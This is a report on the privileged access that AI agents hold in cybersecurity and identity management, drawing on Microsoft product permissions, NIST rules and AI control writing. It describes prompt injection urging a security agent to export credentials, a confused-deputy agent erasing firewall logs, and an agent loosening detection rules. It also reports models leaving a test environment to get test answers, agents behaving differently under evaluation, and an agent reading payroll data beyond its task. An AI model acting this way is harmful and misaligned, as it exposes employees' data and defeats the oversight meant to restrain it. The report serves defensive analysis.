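# Privileged access held by AI systems in cybersecurity and identity management

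## What do security and identity systems do, and what is privileged access?

Organisations control their computer systems partly through identity management and security operations. Identity management determines who may use what. Someone opens an account for a new employee, software checks the employee's identity at each sign-in, and someone closes the account when the employee leaves. Security operations means finding and stopping intruders. The team that does this, together with its tools, is called a security operations centre (SOC).

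Organisations have begun to hand parts of their security and identity management work to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, chooses and carries out actions through software tools, often over many steps. To do this work, an agent needs some of the permissions that human staff hold. These permissions are unusual because they apply across the whole organisation, and a few of them let the holder change what everyone else is allowed to do.

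The example below follows one incident from start to finish to show which systems handle it. The company, which has 1,000 employees, is fictional, but the permissions come from the documentation of real products.

### A stolen password

Suppose an intruder signs in to a company's systems with the user name and correct password of Maria, who works in accounts. The sign-in page belongs to the identity provider, the central service that checks who someone is and confirms it to the company's other systems. After checking the password once, the identity provider issues tokens, which email, payroll and the other systems accept in place of a password. Microsoft's instructions for revoking a user's access describe two types. An access token gives access to a particular resource and lasts one hour by default. A refresh token lets the application get the next access token without prompting the user,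 for as long as the user remains authorised. The intruder now has the same access as Maria and needed no special permission to get it.

The identity provider also records the sign-in. A log-collection system copies such records from the identity provider, the mail server and the laptops into one store and compares them with detection rules. One rule matches because Maria's account has never signed in at night or from this country before. The system raises an alert and opens a ticket in the system staff use to track who is handling what. It needs permission to read the records of all 1,000 employees and to create tickets, but it has no power over Maria's account.

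The night-shift analyst opens the ticket and sees sign-in records that look suspicious. Records from endpoint protection, the security software on each computer that can watch, block and isolate it, show that an unfamiliar program has been running on Maria's laptop since the previous afternoon. The program probably captured her password. To see these records, the analyst needs permission to read security data. In Microsoft's published list of permissions for its security products, that permission covers incidents, alerts, investigations and devices, while reading the contents of people's email requires a separate one.

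In the ticket, the analyst now recommends disabling the account and isolating the laptop. The shift lead approves, and the analyst disables the account in the identity provider. Microsoft's instructions require one administrative role to disable an ordinary employee's account and a different one, Privileged Authentication Administrator, to disable an administrator's account.

Disabling the account does not immediately end the intruder's access. The analyst also revokes the refresh tokens so that no application can obtain a new access token in Maria's name, but an access token already issued may keep working until it expires. Some web applications also issue their own session tokens after sign-in, which the identity provider cannot directly revoke. Microsoft offers a feature that cancels tokens in near real time, but only for applications built to support it.

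The analyst next uses endpoint protection to isolate Maria's laptop. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* describes isolation as disconnecting the machine from the network while keeping its connection to the security service, which continues to monitor it. The analyst needs access to the laptop's device group and a role that allows active remediation. If the laptop is switched off, the service retries for up to three days. Isolating the laptop interrupts one person's work, but isolating a server that runs Microsoft's Hyper-V, which hosts many simulated computers on one physical machine, blocks network traffic for all of them. According to Microsoft, security software can already isolate a workstation without waiting for an analyst, but only for a limited time and with staff able to release it.

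In the morning a technician removes the program, Maria proves who she is to the helpdesk and sets a new password, and an administrator re-enables her account and releases the laptop. A review then finds that her account still belongs to a group that can approve payments, left over from a job she gave up two years ago. An identity administrator removes her from the group. Unlike the other steps, this one changes what Maria may do from now on, and the person who can remove her from the group can also add people to it.

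### Four kinds of permission

The incident used four kinds of permission, and they matter more than the names of the products.

| Kind of permission | In the incident | Example from Microsoft's list |
|---|---|---|
| To read | The analyst studies the sign-in and laptop records | View incidents, alerts and devices |
| To recommend | The analyst proposes two steps in the ticket | Create remediation tickets and submit requests |
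| To act on a machine or account | The analyst disables the account and isolates the laptop | Take response actions; run scripts on devices remotely |
| To change who holds permissions | The identity administrator edits the payments group | Manage device groups and roles |

Real products do not always divide permissions this way. In Microsoft's list, a single "Response" permission covers taking action, approving or dismissing pending actions, and managing the lists of what automation blocks and allows. A company that wanted its shift lead to approve steps without being able to start them could not arrange that with this permission alone. Recommending can also become acting, in effect, if the shift lead approves every recommendation without reading it. In the trade article *When AI Agents in the SOC Become the New Insider*, Patel (2025) advises companies to log which steps an AI suggested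 and a human approved, partly to find out where staff accept the advice without scrutiny.

The permission to tune detection rules is important but doesn't fit the table well. Whoever holds it decides whether a sign-in at two in the morning raises an alert, without touching any account or laptop or granting anyone access.

### Privileged access and the rules around it

Privileged access is permission to change systems, security settings or other people's access, beyond what an ordinary user has. Official definitions are similar. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *privileged user* as someone trusted "to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users are not authorized to perform". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Privileged user accounts* lists the ability to modify system configurations, account privileges, event logs and the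 security configurations of applications. It also includes users with limited privileges who can still bypass some of a system's controls. Tuning detection rules is privileged under both definitions. Reading alone mostly is not, although someone who can read every log in the company can learn a great deal about its 1,000 employees and its weak points.

Most privileged access is idle most of the time. Standing privilege is access that stays on whether or not anyone is using it. The analyst who could disable Maria's account on Tuesday, for example, could have done so on any day of the previous year. The alternative is just-in-time access, which lasts only for one task. Standing privilege tends to accumulate, as Maria's payments group did. Patel describes the same thing happening with AI when a team gives a trial agent broad access "just for testing". Six months later, the account is still live,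 still has too many permissions, and has become part of daily operations.

Least privilege is an older rule that gives each person or program only the permissions its task needs. NIST's catalogue of controls, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Least Privilege*, explicitly applies the rule to processes acting on behalf of users, so it covered software before AI agents existed. Agents make the rule harder to follow because the permissions they need are harder to predict than those of a script that copies files every night. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), asks the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed".

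Separation of duties, the other rule, divides a sensitive action so that no single person or program can complete it alone. The shift lead's approval was an example. The rule is meant to force anyone planning fraud or damage to collude with at least one other person, as the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* explains. NIST's version, in STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties*, adds that security staff who administer access should not also administer audit. Otherwise the identity administrator could add a friend to the payments group and then delete the record of it.

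### How an AI agent receives access

Suppose the company now gives the night analyst's job to an AI agent. Patel writes that such an agent is usually a language model that has one or more service accounts (accounts that belong to a program instead of a person) and is connected through software tools to log collection, endpoint protection and ticketing. The surrounding program passes the text of the alert to the model, which produces a request, perhaps for the past week of sign-ins on Maria's account. The program sends this request to the log store with credentials, the secret key or token that proves which account is making the request. It then returns the result to the model, which produces its next request. The permissions attach to the credentials, so the model's output can trigger any action the credentials allow.

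The agent may have its own credentials. Microsoft describes such an agent as signing in under its own identity, separate from any user's, and working with the permissions assigned to it. Microsoft has an administrator grant these permissions and blocks agents from holding certain high-risk ones. The agent can run overnight unattended, and one of Microsoft's examples monitors network logs for security operations.

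The agent may instead act through a person's account, using a token that a signed-in user has delegated to it. It then acts on that user's behalf, so what it can do depends on who the user is. For example, it can end someone else's sessions only if the signed-in user holds a suitable role. Microsoft lists helpdesk administrator among the least privileged roles that allow this.

When an agent borrows a person's identity, its access can be kept no wider than that person's. But if the log reads "disabled by the night analyst", an investigator may not be able to tell whether the analyst or the agent made the decision, and Patel reports that many organisations do not record the difference. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends that developers build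 each agent as a distinct identity with its own keys. However, giving an agent its own identity also makes it easy to leave it with standing privilege.

An agent's effect depends on both its permissions and how much it does without being asked. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-step scale that runs from a model that only answers, through assistants that follow explicit instructions, to systems that plan, act and learn continuously. With the analyst's credentials, an assistant near the bottom of the scale disables Maria's account only when told to, while an agent near the top finds the alert, judges it and disables the account itself.

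### Error, manipulation and unintended goals

An agent with this access can do harm in three ways. One is by being wrong. If Maria signs in from a conference abroad, the agent might lock her out on the morning of her talk, even though the sign-in is hers. Even an agent that only reads data can make mistakes. Patel describes an "AI analyst" at a large financial firm that queried personnel and payroll data during a phishing investigation because its instruction was vague and its access was too broad. He does not name the firm and the story can't be verified, but the mistake is a fairly ordinary one.

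An outsider can also manipulate the agent. Much of what a security agent reads comes from attackers, because its job is to examine their activity. An intruder can write a sentence into an email, a log entry or a ticket note telling the agent to ignore its rules and export every credential it can see. A language model may follow that sentence, though a human analyst would find it odd. This is called prompt injection. An employee can manipulate the agent too. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical agent that installs software patches on every device. An employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow both. When someone with little privilege gets a trusted program to use its greater privileges for them, security specialists call the program a confused deputy.

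The third source of harm is the system's own goals. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The same guidance gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they cause reboots. At Maria's company, an agent scored on how few alerts stay open might loosen the detection rules. Unlike an error, this would not be fixed by giving the agent more information. An agent that had wrongly locked Maria out could restore her account on learning that she was travelling, but the agent that loosened the rules is not missing any facts about the alerts, and more information would only help it do the same thing better.

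It can be hard to tell whether an AI system's unexpected action came from misaligned goals or a misread request. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that removed another customer from a waiting list while booking gym classes for its user. The Australian authorities cited the incident as an example of goal misalignment and unintended behaviour, though misreading the request could have produced the same result. Misreading is a less likely explanation for a case from July 2026. According to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), OpenAI models with some safeguards deliberately switched off left their test environment and entered another company's systems to obtain the solution to the test they had been set.

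NIST drew a similar distinction for people in its text on privileged functions (copied at CSF Tools' *03.01.07*), which covers misuse by authorised users, intentional or not, and by unauthorised outsiders. The distinction matters because the defences differ. Testing can reveal how often an agent errs, and filters can catch some of the text that outsiders plant. Both are less dependable against a system that behaves well while someone is testing it, and the joint guidance warns that agents may change their behaviour under evaluation.

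A misaligned AI system could do damage in many jobs, so singling out security and identity management needs a justification. Booth and colleagues list security alongside office work and software development as uses of agents in companies, and attach an elevated risk to security because its data are sensitive. That concern is about what an agent can read. A stronger reason for concern is that an agent with permission to change roles, rules and logs can alter the controls meant to restrain it. However, a security agent that may only read and recommend has none of these permissions, and an agent that deploys software to every machine in the company also reaches all 1,000 employees. This leaves open whether work in security and identity management gives an AI system more leverage, meaning control over other systems and people out of proportion to its task, than the other jobs organisations give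 to AI.

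## What access do AI systems in these jobs hold today?

Most of the AI agents that Microsoft sells for identity management can read a lot about who has access to what in an organisation, but can change little of it without a person's approval. An older form of automation in Microsoft's security products can do more without approval, such as disconnecting a laptop or disabling an account before an analyst looks at the case.

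Microsoft is a convenient example because its products cover both jobs and it publishes what each agent may do. Entra is its identity provider, and Defender is its family of security products, including endpoint protection. Entra checks sign-ins against rules called Conditional Access policies, one of which might require anyone signing in from abroad to confirm it on their phone as well. Administrators can test a new policy in report-only mode, which records what the policy would have done to each sign-in without blocking anyone.

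The table sorts the products by the four kinds of permission from Maria's case, based on Microsoft's own descriptions. A preview is a version that customers can use before general release.

| Kind of permission | Product | What it may do | Does it run without a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To read | Identity Risk Management Agent (preview) | Read risk warnings, sign-in and audit logs, and user details | Yes, daily or continuously |
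| To read | Conditional Access Optimization Agent | Read policies, roles, group membership and audit logs | Yes, daily by default |
| To recommend | Conditional Access Optimization Agent | Suggest new policies and changes to existing ones | Yes, by default |
| To recommend | Access Review Agent (ended March 2026) | Recommend keeping or removing someone's access | Yes, but a human reviewer made the decision |
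| To act on a machine or account | Security Alert Triage Agent | Close alerts as false alarms | Yes, once a customer sets it up |
| To act on a machine or account | Automatic attack disruption in Defender | Isolate devices and disable accounts | Yes, by default |
| To act on a machine or account | Application Lifecycle Management Agent (preview) | Create and disable applications | Unclear |
| To change who holds permissions | Conditional Access Optimization Agent | Create policies in report-only mode | Only if an administrator allows it |

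The last row doesn't quite fit its category. A Conditional Access policy doesn't change anyone's permissions, only the conditions for using them. But a policy that stops Maria from signing in keeps her out of payroll as effectively as removing her from the payroll group would.

### An agent that drafts sign-in rules

Microsoft's Conditional Access agent checks whether existing policies cover the users, applications and AI agents that appeared in the previous 24 hours. Microsoft says each run covers up to 300 users and 150 applications. If a company takes on ten temporary staff on Monday and no policy requires them to confirm sign-ins on a phone, the agent should notice by Tuesday and propose one. An administrator can accept the proposal with one click. The agent does not change existing policies without an administrator's explicit approval.

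Microsoft's *Conditional Access Optimization Agent Settings* lists eleven permissions that the agent's identity receives automatically. Ten are read-only, but they cover every policy, the audit log, group memberships and administrative role assignments, so the agent can see fairly completely how the company using it controls access. The eleventh lets the agent create policies, apparently only in report-only mode, since the permission's name ends in "RO".

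Microsoft has restricted the agent's use of that eleventh permission, which lets it create policies. In a January 2026 version of the settings page, the agent could create report-only policies by default, and a customer who wanted to approve them first had to change a setting. By June the default had reversed, so the agent cannot create even a report-only policy until an administrator allows it. The agent's list of permissions has not changed, so it still holds the permission to create policies, but a product setting blocks its use. This is probably weaker than removing the permission, because Entra would reject a request from an agent that lacked the permission, while the setting works only if the agent's software enforces it.

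Approval can also happen outside Entra, in the ticketing system ServiceNow. Through a preview connection, the agent opens a change request there for each suggestion, tracks its status, and can make the change automatically once someone approves the request. The approver may be working through a queue of unrelated IT requests. It's not obvious whose authority the agent uses to make the change, because none of its eleven permissions allows it to edit an existing policy or turn one on.

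For suitable new policies, the agent plans a gradual rollout by default. Microsoft describes a five-phase rollout that starts with small, low-risk groups and pauses automatically if the policy affects users in unexpected ways. Each phase follows the last after a set number of days, so an administrator's single approval may lead to a rule that covers every employee some weeks later.

Approving a suggestion can even give the approver new access. Microsoft says that when an administrator accepts a suggestion to add users to a policy, Entra puts those users in a new group and makes the administrator the group's owner. Ownership is a small permission, but the administrator didn't ask for it, and someone will have to remember to remove it.

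### From an administrator's identity to its own

The agent's access used to be much wider. Microsoft stated in its 2025 documentation that the agent ran with the permissions of the user who enabled it, even if the task needed fewer. That user had to hold at least the Security Administrator role. To get suggestions about devices managed through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, customers had to run the agent either as a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in Entra, or as a user with both the Conditional Access Administrator and Global Reader roles. When run as a Global Administrator, a tool for suggesting sign-in rules had control over the company's whole identity system.

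This arrangement also conflicted with just-in-time access. Microsoft's tool for that purpose, Privileged Identity Management, lets an administrator activate a role for a limited period. If an administrator activates the role one morning and starts the agent, the role will have expired when the agent runs again under the administrator's identity the next morning, and the run will fail. Microsoft therefore warned customers against setting up the agent with an account that lacked standing permissions. It told customers who had already done so to remove the agent and enable it again from an account with standing permissions.

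The warning meant that a company that had taken standing privilege away from its administrators had to make an exception for the agent, even though Microsoft was addressing reliability and wasn't recommending standing privilege as good security.

Each agent that a customer turned on after 17 November 2025 has its own identity instead of using that of the person who activated it. Microsoft has dropped the warning from its list of limitations. Customers with older installations can switch to a separate agent identity but can't switch back.

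This change greatly reduced the agent's access, from everything one administrator could do to eleven named permissions. It should also make the logs easier to read, because the agent's actions no longer appear under an administrator's name. The agent still has standing privilege, since Microsoft describes no step in which it activates its permissions for a run and gives them up afterwards.

### Recommending who keeps access

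A periodic access review would have caught Maria's leftover membership in the payments group. Microsoft's Access Review Agent helped managers and other reviewers with these checks, and of the products in the table, it came closest to approving access itself. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID Gets AI-Powered Tool to Streamline Access Decisions* reported at the preview's launch that the agent ran under the identity of the administrator who activated it. The Conditional Access agent also started this way. The Access Review Agent later got its own identity.

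Microsoft says that a fixed scoring method, rather than the language model, produced each recommendation to approve or deny access. It used signals such as whether the person had signed in recently, had left the company, or resembled others with the same access. The language model then wrote the justification and discussed it with the reviewer in a chat. The reviewer submitted the final decision under their own identity. The agent did not support the most sensitive reviews, those of Entra's administrative roles, or any review with more than 35 decisions.

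The agent's six technical permissions were all read-only, according to the copy of Microsoft's page preserved in *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026). Even so, the justifications showed reviewers some information that they could not get outside the review. An agent with broad read access can give the people who talk to it part of that access, even if it never changes a permission.

Microsoft announced that it would not move the agent to general release and would remove the preview on 27 March 2026. It cited customer feedback but did not say what the feedback was, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the agent's recommendations were unsafe or poor.

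### An agent whose powers are hard to pin down

The access held by the preview agent for managing applications is hard to classify. An application is any program that relies on Entra for sign-in, such as Maria's payroll system. Microsoft lists the agent's permissions as read access to network logs, users, applications and recommendations. In the same table, it says the agent's identity has role-based access for "any write actions", such as creating and disabling applications.

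Disabling the payroll application would lock out everyone who uses it, but a customer who checked only the permissions line would conclude that the agent couldn't do this. The agent probably uses the listed permissions to read data and an administrative role, which Microsoft doesn't name, to make changes. That seems to conflict with Microsoft's general rules for agents, which block the permission to manage all applications and don't include either of the two application administrator roles among those agents may hold. Microsoft may exempt its own agents, or this one may have a narrower grant.

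cloudscout.one's *Microsoft Security Copilot App Lifecycle Management Agent in Microsoft Entra*, which reproduces Microsoft's product plans, describes an agent that recommends adding newly discovered applications to Entra and then handles the setup, including "least-privilege scoping". The plans don't make clear how much the agent does unprompted. If this scoping means choosing what each new application can access, the agent also belongs in the table's last row.

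### What customers may add

Microsoft gives the permissions above to its own agents. Customers can also build or buy agents, give them Entra identities and choose their roles, but Microsoft blocks the most dangerous choices. Agents cannot be Global Administrators or hold the roles for managing users or assigning privileged roles. Administrators also cannot grant them permission to edit all users or all role assignments.

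Some of the permitted roles carry more power than Microsoft's description of them as "lower privileged roles (such as a reader role)" suggests. The list includes Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and Teams Administrator, which run a company's email, shared files and chat. It also includes Customer LockBox Access Approver, whose holder can approve requests from Microsoft's support staff to see the company's data. An agent with that role could in principle approve access to sensitive data, though the list doesn't show whether any customer has set one up to do so.

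Agents can also inherit permissions. An administrator can attach permissions to a blueprint, the template from which a company creates its agents, and every agent made from it receives them. This saves administrators from granting permissions to each agent separately, but it also means that broad permissions given to a blueprint extend to agents created later.

### Security products that act first

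Defender's automatic attack disruption goes further than any of the identity agents whose powers are clear. It combines signals from several security products to identify and contain an attack in progress. Microsoft says it can isolate a device when its analysis indicates "with high confidence" that an attacker is using the device as a foothold, though this feature is still in preview. It can also suspend a user's account. If it had been running at Maria's company and its confidence had been high enough, it might have suspended her account and isolated her laptop before the night analyst opened the ticket.

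Microsoft Defender's automated attack disruption is on by default. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft Defender Brings Automated Attack Disruption to Endpoints* (2023) attributed this to a Microsoft vice president when the feature reached endpoint protection. Jeffrey Appel, who blogs about Microsoft's security products, confirms it for customers who have set up the required products and notes that the feature relies partly on AI models. Neither description suggests that a language model chooses its next step, so the feature is an AI system but not an AI agent as this report uses the term.

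Customers can limit this access, but some may not realise that they need to. Defender lets a company set how much remediation happens automatically on each group of devices. Microsoft explains that attack disruption can still act without manual approval at the level called "Semi", though the name may suggest that a person approves each step. A company that doesn't want attack disruption to act on its payroll server has to exclude the server, and Microsoft advises against exclusions in *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* because they weaken the protection.

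The account that carries out these actions may also have far more power than they require. According to Microsoft's 2024 documentation, the software disabled accounts through the domain controller's LocalSystem account. The domain controller is the server that holds a Windows network's user accounts, and LocalSystem is a built-in account with almost complete control of it. The product uses this power for a few defined actions, but a serious software fault or an attacker who took over the product might go beyond them.

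The triage agents use language models and act on alerts. Microsoft introduced one in March 2025 for emails that employees report as suspicious. It resolves false alarms by itself and, according to Microsoft, passes on only the malicious cases that need human expertise. Its successor, the Security Alert Triage Agent, also covers cloud systems and, in preview, some identity alerts. Microsoft says these include alerts about accounts compromised after a password spray, which tries a few common passwords on many accounts.

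Closing an alert doesn't change an account or isolate a laptop, but if the agent wrongly closes the alert about Maria's night-time sign-in, the intruder stays signed in and the analyst never investigates. Microsoft has the agent give a written reason for each verdict, so the mistake could be found later if someone reads the closed cases.

Other companies' agents mostly appear in this documentation as advisers. In June 2025, Microsoft's catalogue included four agents from outside firms. For example, BlueVoyant's agent assessed a security operations centre's tools and recommended improvements, and Fletch's helped decide which threats to deal with first. The catalogue's descriptions are short and do not list the agents' permissions. They also do not show what these firms or their competitors allow agents to do in products sold elsewhere.

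### What companies do with their own agents

Product documentation describes the access a supplier intended, but use after deployment can differ, as with the "AI analyst" mentioned earlier that queried payroll data. In Patel's account, the agent's job was to search logs, summarise alerts, draft tickets and suggest next steps, all of which involve only reading and recommending. It queried the payroll records while trying to "gather full employee context". Nobody had approved that use, and the firm learned of it only through an audit. One unverified story is weak evidence of how often this happens, but the mechanism is believable because companies grant read access more freely than other kinds.

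Patel also reports that some teams let agents directly update detection rules and alert routing. Each change is small, but after a few dozen, the company may be detecting different things than before, without anyone having reviewed the overall difference as they would review a firewall change.

### Adoption and survey figures

It is hard to say how common any of this is. Microsoft reports that the Conditional Access agent finds an average of 26 policy gaps per customer per month and that 73% of the customers using it have made "meaningful improvements" to their security. Microsoft doesn't say how many customers either figure covers, so the figures don't show how many organisations use the agent. It also decides what counts as a gap and as a meaningful improvement. The figures suggest that administrators often act on the agent's advice, but they don't show whether the advice was right.

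Figures on excess permissions come largely from firms that sell products or services to reduce them. *AI Agents Are Creating Insider Security Threat Blind Spots, Research Finds* (Jackson, 2026) describes a mid-2025 survey of American IT leaders by BeyondID, which sells identity services. Only 30% of organisations regularly mapped which critical systems their non-human identities (accounts that belong to software) could reach. Only 6% of security leaders called securing these identities their hardest problem, while 37% named AI impersonation of users as their top concern. Jackson does not give the sample size.

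The 30% figure is the most useful of these, but it measures whether companies have mapped permissions, not whether those permissions are sensible. Non-human identities also include the ordinary service accounts that companies had long before AI agents. Jackson's article carries a sponsored block for Exabeam, a security supplier, and describes an Exabeam product for monitoring agents. Everyone involved in the survey has a reason to find the problem large, though that doesn't make the survey false.

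Among the respondents who worked in healthcare, 61% reported an identity-related attack on their organisation. Jackson presents this figure alongside the sector's rapid adoption of AI agents, but it doesn't show that the agents contributed. It includes identity-related attacks whether or not an agent was involved, and attackers have other reasons to target hospitals.

The same caution would apply to a survey that asked about permissions directly. If it found that companies whose agents had broad permissions had twice as many security incidents as the rest, size alone could explain the result, because large companies tend to have more agents, more permissions and more attackers. The incidents could also come first, since a company that has just had one looks for excess permissions and finds them. Companies with poor records may not notice incidents or excess permissions. Better evidence would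 come from following the same companies before and after they cut their agents' permissions, or from investigations showing that an agent used a permission it didn't need.

### How broad is the access?

The Conditional Access agent has broader permissions than an AI assistant in an ordinary office job. An assistant that reads an employee's email with her consent can read only that mailbox, while the agent can read the policies, roles and group memberships of the whole company. The agent still has less power than the people who do the same work, because it needs approval from a human Conditional Access Administrator to turn a policy on, which the administrator can do directly.

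The claim is well supported for access to read data, but much less so for access to make changes. Attack disruption is the clearest exception because it is on by default and acts across an organisation without human approval, although it can take only a few kinds of action, and staff can reverse them. The application agent may be another exception if its unnamed role grants as much access as its described actions suggest. Microsoft has also reduced some access. Within about a year, it replaced borrowed administrator identities with short lists of permissions and stopped the Conditional Access agent from creating policies by default.

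But Microsoft's customers can give agents more access than the defaults allow. For example, a company can make an agent an Exchange Administrator, and that decision would appear in the company's own records but not in any supplier's documentation.

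## Why do these jobs come with such broad access?

Security and identity systems have broad access partly because the work fails without it, and partly because narrow access takes more effort to set up. To tell which reason applies to a permission, we can ask what would go wrong without it. Nobody would notice the intruder using Maria's account without sign-in records, but the "AI analyst" in Patel's story could probably have investigated the phishing emails just as well without payroll records.

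### What the work requires

An intrusion leaves traces in several systems, and each trace can look harmless on its own. Priyesh Bansal, who leads identity and security work at the AI company Cerebras, says in an interview with SC Media (2026) that threats are rarely visible in a single log. Maria's unusual sign-in could have been a holiday, and the unfamiliar program on her laptop could have been something she installed, but together they suggest a stolen password. Whoever investigates has to see both records, and they need the same view of all 1,000 employees because nobody knows whose password an intruder will steal next.

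Security logs may not be enough to detect an intruder. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) sets out Google's plans for controlling access by people and AI agents. In one of its examples, an attacker buys a software contractor's stolen credentials and starts opening documents unrelated to the contractor's work. To detect this, a system has to compare what the documents are about with what the contractor is working on, so it also needs personnel and project records.

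The work also requires the power to act within minutes. *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities* (2026) proposes a test in which an AI system must predict what will happen if it does nothing. One listed consequence is the spread of ransomware, software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment, to neighbouring machines. If it reaches another laptop every ten minutes, six more will be infected during an hour's wait for approval.

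Security software has to be on every machine because some evidence of an attack exists only on the machine itself. When ransomware starts on a laptop whose owner signed in that morning, the identity provider has no record of anything unusual, but software on the laptop can detect a program rewriting hundreds of files and stop it. An intruder can work unobserved on any laptop that lacks the software.

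Finally, a helpdesk can't do its job without authority over other people's accounts, if only to reset forgotten passwords. That authority is dangerous. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes how attackers exploited it at the British retailer Marks & Spencer in 2025 by posing as an employee and persuading an outside IT provider to reset the login details. They then copied a file containing scrambled versions of every user's password, and the company had to suspend online orders for 46 days.

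These jobs don't require one account to hold all these powers, or to hold them permanently. An investigator who needs to know when Maria received an email doesn't always need to read it.

### How agents end up with more than they need

Least privilege is "rarely achieved", according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026). People use AI agents because they can adapt to a task as it unfolds, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that this tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. Some agent software also makes it difficult to grant narrower access. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) gives the example of IronClaw, which has only four permissions to govern what its tools may do.

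Agents get broad access partly because their needs are hard to predict. Kurtz and Krawiecka point out that an agent's fourth step depends on what it found in the third, and that it may start several further agents, each with its own needs. Anyone who fixes the permissions in advance must therefore choose between granting too much, which creates risk, and granting too little, which breaks the task. Kurtz and Krawiecka call this choice unavoidable in one passage and a "false dilemma" in another. Both descriptions make sense, because the choice is unavoidable if permissions are fixed before the agent starts but much less severe if they can be adjusted during the task.

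*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured a version of this trade-off using 600 office tasks at a fictional company, each labelled with the permissions it needed out of a possible 15. A language model read each task description and predicted the permissions before any work began. On 100 tasks reserved for testing, a small model trained to make these predictions withheld a necessary permission in 21% of cases and granted an unnecessary one in 23%. The corresponding rates for Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, were 11% and 42%.

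Loosening the settings raised Haiku's average excess access, weighted by risk, from 1.12 to 2.88, on a scale where granting all 15 permissions counts as 31. Even at the loosest setting, Haiku withheld a necessary permission in 10% of cases. Before the experiment, Noyan had decided that a usable system should fail fewer than 10% of tasks and be right about at least 90% of the permissions it granted. No setting of either model met both conditions. A company that can't tolerate a failed task will probably give its agents a lot of access they rarely use.

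Developers also often give a program broad permissions because that is the quickest way to get it working, even when its tasks are predictable. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe how nobody narrows these permissions later. Patel's agent with access "just for testing" followed this pattern. An unnecessary permission can go unnoticed because it doesn't produce an error message the same day, as a missing one would. The account can even remain after the project ends. Kurtz and Krawiecka cite data from Veza, an identity-security company, showing that one in 20 software identities on Amazon's cloud has full administrator privileges. That figure covers all kinds of software, so it is weak evidence about AI agents in particular.

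Shared accounts also give agents more access than they need, because an account used by several agents must have every permission that any of them needs. Suppose an agent that sorts alerts shares an API key, a secret that a program uses in place of a password, with an agent that isolates laptops. The sorting agent can then isolate laptops too. Kurtz and Krawiecka report that 45.6% of teams use shared keys when agents identify themselves to each other, although they credit the figure to different surveys in different places. Borrowing a person's account has a similar effect. Microsoft's early Conditional Access agent, for example, needed an administrator's standing permissions.

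Access reviews should catch some of this, but companies designed them for employees. A manager can say whether Maria still approves payments, and the company can ask when she changes jobs. An agent doesn't change jobs or resign, and it may have no manager. A company can still name a person responsible for each agent, so Kurtz and Krawiecka's conclusion that companies cannot apply these reviews to agents seems too strong. A bigger obstacle is the number of software identities, which the estimates they cite put at 17 to 144 per person. Even at the lowest estimate, Maria's company would have 17,000 to review.

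People may also grant access for the wrong reasons. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a user study in which people became less willing to grant permissions after an agent made mistakes. This is sensible, but it suggests that people judge the agent's past performance as well as what the next task needs. An agent that has worked well for months may collect permissions just because nobody has had a reason to refuse.

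### Security from outsiders and security from insiders

Companies already trust some people with broad access, and they guard against those people differently than they guard against the public. In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) argues that AI workers will be hard to fit into either approach. Shlegeris works on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.

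Security against outsiders relies on fixed technical limits. Nothing a person types into a Facebook post should let them read a stranger's private messages, and software enforces this without an employee checking each post. Fixed limits work well for users because there are many of them and each needs only a few kinds of access.

Facebook's engineers need much more access than its users do. Some can reach the machines that hold users' data, and any of them could hide something harmful in the code they write. A fixed rule can't easily separate a harmful change from a useful one, so companies rely on other engineers to approve sensitive commands and review code. This takes a lot of human work, but there are far fewer engineers than users. Engineers also get fewer chances to find a weakness, because a company that catches one trying can fire them or have them arrested.

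Shlegeris claims that AI workers combine the hard parts of managing engineers' access and managing users' access. They will need broad, detailed access like engineers, so fixed limits won't be enough, and they will be numerous like users, so people won't be able to review everything they do. He thinks security staff at AI companies often expect to keep AI workers behind small, carefully restricted systems, and that the AI workers won't be able to do their jobs that way.

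Shlegeris says he is unsure about this, and he was writing about AI companies that use their own models for engineering and research. He also describes a spectrum, since companies already give engineers pre-approved, safe actions where they can. His argument applies to a security operations centre only if the work there is similarly hard to restrict.

### Can companies keep the access narrow?

Some replies to Shlegeris draw on how companies limit their human staff's access. One commenter points out that developers would work faster with full control of the live servers and database, yet most software companies don't give it to them. Another describes large companies where, ideally, the people who run most systems don't control the logs of their own actions or the service that grants access. If companies can limit staff access even when it's inconvenient, they can do the same with AI agents.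 For example, one agent might write code, another review it, and a third guard sensitive data.

Limiting an agent's access is technically feasible. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a system that shows an agent's language model only the tools on its approved list. In one example role, a tool for looking up the network's layout works only for three named data centres.

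Dividing roles may protect less against misaligned agents than against dishonest staff. People in different jobs usually have different interests. One commenter argues that an accountant and an electrician would struggle to agree on a scheme to cheat their employer, but would find it much easier if they shared a brain. Agents built on the same model come closer to that. Dividing roles would still limit what a mistaken agent could do, or an outsider who stole one agent's key. But a single agent that does the whole job is cheaper and easier to build, which creates commercial pressure against dividing roles.

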